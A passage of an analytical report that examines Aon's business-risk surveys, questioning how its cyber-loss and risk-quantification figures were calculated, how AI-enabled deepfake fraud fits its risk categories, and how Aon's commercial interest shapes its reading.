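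Both trends can be real. More incidents may hit the same companies, or companies may stop more of them before they cause a loss. The 2025 sample also had fewer American and technology companies. But nothing in the survey suggests that the spread of AI between 2023 and 2025 led more companies to lose money from cyber attacks. The survey does not record the size of the losses, so those that occurred may have been larger.

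### Whether only 13 percent have quantified cyber risk

Aon's *Geopolitical Volatility Surges into Top 10 Business Risks for the First Time* (2025), the press release for the latest survey, states that only 13 percent of respondents had quantified their cyber risk, and links this to underinsurance. The figure was also 13 percent in 2023, when Aon called it "concerning". It probably understates how many companies have quantified this risk.

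The number comes from a table of six possible steps. For cyber risk in 2025, the table gives:

- 23.9 percent for assessing the risk;
- 22.2 percent for a continuity plan;
- 23.7 percent for a risk management plan;
- 15.9 percent for looking into insurance and other finance;
- 12.9 percent for quantifying the risk;
- 1.4 percent for anything else.

These figures add up to exactly 100. A company can take several of these steps, so percentages of companies should add up to much more. Aon more likely divided by the number of answers. If so, quantification made up about 13 of every 100 steps that respondents reported, not 13 of every 100 companies.

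The total would also be 100 if each respondent could choose only one step, but the 2023 results make that unlikely. All ten rows of the table Aon published that year add up to 100, allowing for rounding. But in the key findings for the same year, Aon charted the same six steps across the top ten risks, and those figures add up to 121.

Quantification averages 12.9 percent in the 2023 table and is 17 percent in the chart. Dividing 17 by 1.21 converts it to a share of answers, about 14 percent, which is close to the table's average. The table and the chart therefore appear to show the same answers counted in two ways, though Aon does not explain how it calculated either.

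If 12.9 percent is a share of answers rather than of companies, the true share of companies that have quantified cyber risk depends on how many steps each one reported. It would be about 26 percent if companies reported an average of two steps, and about 39 percent if they reported three. Quantification would still be the least common of the five named steps for cyber risk, so Aon's complaint that companies neglect it would still have some support, even though 12.9 percent would understate how many companies do it.

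The same problem affects comparisons over time. Aon reported that 14 percent of respondents quantified their top ten risks in 2025, compared with 17 percent in 2023. The 14 percent probably comes from the table, where the cyber figure is 12.9. If so, the matching number for 2023 is also 12.9, and quantification rose slightly instead of falling.

Aon's *From Threats to Tools* makes the stronger claim that only 14 percent of financial institutions "actively model" their top risks. The survey table has a step for quantifying a risk but none for modelling it, and a company could have estimated a cost once without modelling anything since.

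In 2023 Aon also argued that poor quantification had played "a major role" in keeping some risks in the top ten. The figures suggest that cause and effect may be reversed. Commodity prices and economic slowdown had the highest quantification figures and were also the two risks from which most respondents reported losses. Companies probably quantify risks that have already cost them money. If so, few will have quantified AI, because they have little loss data. Aon recommends simulating the cost of such risks and gives AI liability as an example, but without past losses the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

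### How Aon connects AI with other risks

Since 2025 Aon has mostly described AI as making other risks worse. Attackers use it to write more convincing phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and to imitate voices and faces. Companies also give attackers more targets when they install their own AI systems. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* (2026) mentions malicious models that researchers found on a public platform. It also describes a database query tool that attackers could manipulate into running their code by giving it crafted instructions.

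Employees can cause a breach without any attacker, for example by uploading confidential data to a personal AI account. Richard Waterer, Aon's consulting head, said in Supply Chain Digital's *Q&A* that automated decisions can create blind spots in which errors "scale quickly". He also said that a failure in one connected system can spread to many companies, and cited a series of cloud outages in 2025 that lasted several hours and that people had attributed to errors in AI tools.

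Aon argues that a breach can damage a company's reputation by making customers lose trust in it, and describes cyber risk for banks as "a trust issue" at its core. AI can also embarrass a company directly by inventing facts, and Aon cites a court filing with incorrect legal citations as an example. In the 2025 key findings, Aon argued that companies rushing to introduce untested AI had already exposed themselves to breaches and reputational harm.

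By 2026 Aon was making this point about risks more generally, writing that "AI is not a single risk" but one that "overlays — and amplifies" existing risks, from cyber attacks and professional errors to employment disputes and claims against directors. This weakens Aon's complaint in 2023 that respondents should have ranked AI higher, since they may have counted its harms under those other risks.

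### A deepfake fraud in the survey's categories

In one of Aon's examples, criminals used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) to defraud the engineering firm Arup of $25 million. In this kind of fraud, a criminal impersonates a senior manager on a call and persuades an employee to transfer money.

Suppose that a company loses money this way and its risk manager then answers Aon's survey. Several entries on the list fit:

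- **Cyber attacks/data breach**, because the criminals used technology to deceive the company, even if they never broke into its network.
- **Fraud or embezzlement**, which is the most literal description.
- **Damage to reputation/brand**, if the story reaches customers and they lose confidence.
- **Artificial intelligence**, if the manager thinks the imitation is what made the fraud possible.

The manager can choose more than one, but probably has limited choices and other risks to consider. Cyber risk is a natural choice because insurers often treat such frauds as cyber incidents. Aon's *Top Risk Leaders Feel Unprepared*, which covers Asia Pacific, reports that deepfakes and other deception drove a 233 percent rise in "fraud-related cyber insurance claims".

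A vote for fraud can affect the ranking more than a vote for cyber risk. Cyber risk is already first, so the published ranking would not change even if a few dozen managers with the same experience all chose it. Fraud was 48th in 2023, low enough for a few votes to move it.

The readiness figures have the same limitation. This company may well be among the 89 percent with a plan for cyber risk, but a plan for restoring systems after a ransomware attack does not stop an employee from paying a convincing impostor. Aon recommends guarding against that by confirming payment requests through a separate channel and requiring several people to approve unusual transactions. A company could do both without calling them an AI plan, so even a readiness figure for AI might not reflect these precautions.

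Insurance makes preparedness even harder to judge. Some insurers are adding endorsements, or changes to a policy's terms, that deal with AI. According to Aon, some of these expand cover, some exclude AI losses outright, and others look like clarifications but narrow the existing cover. Standalone AI policies are narrow, and insurers offer only limited amounts of cover. A company that answered yes to the readiness question because it was insured might therefore find that its policy excludes AI losses.

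Insurance helps less with reputational damage because, Insurance Journal reported, Aon regards it as a risk that companies cannot transfer. Respondents seem to agree. In Aon's 2023 table, looking into insurance or other financing made up 8.9 percent of the steps they reported for reputation and 16 percent of those for cyber risk.

### The evidence for Aon's reading

Aon's articles mix survey results with its own opinions and other organisations' figures. The outside figures in *AI Risk 2026* come mainly from the consultancy McKinsey, the security company CrowdStrike and Stanford University's annual AI Index report.

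| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI ranks 29th now and eighth for 2028 | Survey answers |
| Hasty use of AI causes data breaches and reputational damage | Aon's opinion, with no figure attached |
| AI amplifies existing risks | Aon's opinion |
| Cyber incidents rose 22 percent | Aon's Cyber Risk Report, covering 2024 |
| 88 percent of organisations used AI in 2025 | McKinsey, cited by Aon |
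| People clicked on 54 percent of AI-written phishing emails and 12 percent of traditional ones | CrowdStrike, cited by Aon |
| Harmful AI incidents rose 56 percent in 2024, to 233 | Stanford, cited by Aon |

The phishing comparison comes closest to supporting Aon's argument about attackers, because it measures how well AI deceives people. But a click does not always lead to a loss, and the comparison does not show how often criminals use AI. Stanford's count of 233 incidents is small for the whole world, and a count of known incidents can rise because people report more of them. McKinsey's figure includes any organisation that uses AI in at least one part of its business, so it is a poor guide to how much could go wrong.

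The survey does not test whether AI amplifies other risks. Respondents already ranked cyber risk first in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its rank is not evidence that AI has made it worse. A high rank for cyber and a low one for AI would be consistent with Aon's reading, but also with AI having changed little. Aon could test its reading better by publishing how many of the cyber, fraud and liability claims in its own data involved AI and how much they cost. The 233 percent increase in Asia Pacific is a start, but without the number of claims, it could be a rise from three to ten.

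The link from cyber attacks to reputation has better evidence, though Aon's headline figure makes it look stronger than it is. Aon analysed 1,414 cyber events and found that 56, about 4 percent, became "reputation risk events", after which shareholder value fell by an average of 27 percent. Aon's definition of such an event requires both heavy media attention and a measurable fall in the share price, so the average leaves out every company whose shares did not measurably fall.

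*Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), a study by the advisory firm ISS-Corporate, avoids this problem. It included 176 incidents because they affected at least 10,000 people, regardless of what happened to the share price. It still found a significant and lasting effect on the price, which supports Aon's view that serious breaches damage companies beyond the immediate cost. However, the study covers large incidents at listed American companies, while most of the companies in Aon's sample were private. It also doesn't separate breaches involving AI from the rest.

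### Aon's commercial interest

Aon sells remedies for most of the problems it describes. It finds that few companies quantify their risks and advises them to use analytics, and in *AI Risk 2026* it names its own Cyber Risk Analyzer as a tool for quantifying them. *Aon’s CFO on the No. 1 risk* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Edmund Reese, Aon's finance chief, said using "risk analyzers" in client pitches had raised the firm's success rate in competitive bids by 40 percent.

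Aon now also has a product based on the idea that AI amplifies other risks. The "AI Risk Diagnostic", launched in July 2026, assesses how well a client governs AI and where AI "may create new risks or amplify existing exposures" (Aon, 2026). Waterer promoted it in the announcement. He had earlier described the survey to Supply Chain Digital as a "practical roadmap" for clients deciding where to invest.

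The idea that AI affects every existing risk particularly suits a broker, because it gives clients a reason to review their cyber, crime, employment and directors' cover, all of which Aon arranges. If AI were a single risk, a client might need only one new policy, which few insurers offer. Aon also has a reason to prefer the low 13 percent figure for quantification, though the error, if it is one, could easily be an honest misreading of a table.

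Aon's reading may still be right. Brokers see claims and policy wordings that survey respondents and academics rarely see, and the deepfake example is sound regardless of who gives it. A company that lost money to a deepfake would have suffered a fraud carried out with AI, and would probably have a cyber insurance claim. Aon's commercial interest gives readers more reason to doubt its claims about size and urgency, such as the 27 percent fall in value or the need to act now, than its description of how AI causes losses.
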